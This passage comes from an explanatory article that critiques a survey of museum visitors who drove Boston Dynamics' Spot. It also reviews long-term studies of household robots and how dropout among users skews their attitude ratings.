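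The survey can't show whether driving Spot changed views of other robots. The suitability question was explicitly about Spot. The comfort question was about "a robot", but people who had just driven Spot probably pictured Spot when they answered. In its article, the RAI Institute writes that visitors became more comfortable with having a Spot in their home, which is more specific than the survey question. Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, stood in the same exhibit, so the researchers could have asked about it by name.

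People who come to think better of a robot the size of a large dog may not think better of a humanoid. The exhibit's survey also did not cover privacy, one of the main concerns about household robots.

### Control, contact or a good day out

The analysis covers 753 of the exhibit's 10,943 visitors, or about 7%. They had walked into a robot exhibit and agreed to drive, so they were probably more curious about robots than the average shopper. Comparing each person's answers before and after the drive accounts for that initial enthusiasm, but a drive may still raise enthusiasts' scores more than it would raise nervous people's. The institute builds robots itself, so it has an interest in a favourable result.

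Everyone in the study drove the robot, so there is no comparison group to show what caused the change. Having control over the robot may have caused it, but visitors also had fun, talked to roboticists and answered the same questions twice within about 15 minutes, and some may have guessed which answer the staff hoped for. Visitors who had watched others drive before filling in the first survey were no more comfortable than those who hadn't, which suggests that hands-on experience matters more than seeing the robot. But watching for a moment in a queue is a weak substitute for a proper demonstration.

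A better test would have randomly assigned half of the visitors to drive and half to watch a member of staff drive. The researchers would have needed about 780 people, 390 in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the whole 0.21-point rise at home, and they had almost that many.

*The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* (Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott, 2021) compared people who met a social robot with people who watched a video by a friend who had met it. Meeting the robot changed both the attitudes people stated and their implicit attitudes, which researchers measure indirectly, while the video changed only implicit attitudes. However, Park and colleagues, drawing on a review of studies from 2005 to 2019, describe the evidence on exposure as inconsistent, with results that depend on how people meet the robot.

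If having control is what reassured the visitors, the result may not apply to household robots. Visitors who drove Spot decided where it went, and a staff member had an emergency stop. The owner of a robot that works by itself has much less control over each movement. With NEO, a remote operator may be in control, in which case visitors to the exhibit had the operator's role rather than the owner's. A fairer comparison would have participants sit in a living room while a stranger drives Spot around it.

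A few minutes with Spot are also too short for drawbacks to appear, such as having to charge it, tidy up for it or listen to it at night. Subaru owners, by comparison, had heard their car's alerts many times before they judged them. The RAI Institute itself calls it an open question whether such exhibits can change attitudes in the long term.

### Six months with a robot

The best evidence on longer contact comes from the Netherlands. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, placed 70 robots with users for up to six months and collected their opinions six times. Ratings fell at first and later rose. The researchers see this as an example of the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar.

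Another explanation is that the people who disliked the robot gave up on it. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, report interviews with 21 people in a six-month home study of Karotz, a rabbit-shaped device 30 centimetres high that read the news, played the radio and gave reminders. Some participants stopped using it before the end, and the number of interviews shrank accordingly:

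| Time since the robot arrived | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Day of arrival | 21 |
| 2 weeks | 18 |
| 1 month | 17 |
| 2 months | 13 |
| 6 months | 7 |

The researchers note that by two months, with the people who rejected the robot gone, the rest were more positive about its benefits. Losses on this scale can raise an average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 7 people rate the robot 8 out of 10 throughout and 14 rate it 4. The average at the start is

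(7 × 8 + 14 × 4) / 21 ≈ 5.3,

and once the 14 have left, it is 8. The same could explain part of the later rise among the 70 households. The researchers took the problem seriously enough to collect reasons for refusing or abandoning the robots, for De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk's *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, and they describe research on the subject as scarce.

Interest in Karotz faded. Remarks about exploring what it could do fell from 21% of the experiences people described two weeks after it arrived to 1% after six months, while remarks about being used to it rose from 2% to 22%. One of the seven remaining users found the robot boring, "more like a toy", while another said she would regret losing it. Most of the seven valued its company more than its usefulness, which the researchers had not expected.

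Studies of other robots also describe an early peak followed by a decline. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges* reports this pattern in many aged-care projects. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) found that use of a robot that supports children's learning at home fell as the novelty wore off, but the main activities lasted better than the jokes and dances. People might therefore keep using a household robot that does the laundry for longer than they used Karotz, because laundry needs doing every week.

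Research on robot vacuums offers some support for this. For *Robots in the Wild*, researchers gave Roombas to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) reports that these families changed how they cleaned, named the robot and picked up clutter to help it. Because the researchers supplied the robots, the families' experience doesn't show how many people would have paid for one.

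People may also keep a robot long after they stop needing it. In 2021, 19 families hosted a reading robot for preschoolers. When Zhao and McEwen revisited them four years later, the children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 families still had the robot. Some used it to play music, and others kept it as a souvenir of the child's early years. A small robot is easy to keep on a shelf, so this is weak evidence that the families would have wanted a large one.

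No study appears to have followed households for several months while they lived with a humanoid that does chores. Subscriptions to 1X's NEO, at $499 a month, could test lasting interest more strictly than any questionnaire, because customers who lose interest have a reason to return the robot. If 1X published the share of subscribers who cancel within a year, including those who return the robot in the first few weeks, the figure would cover the people who tend to drop out of long-term studies.
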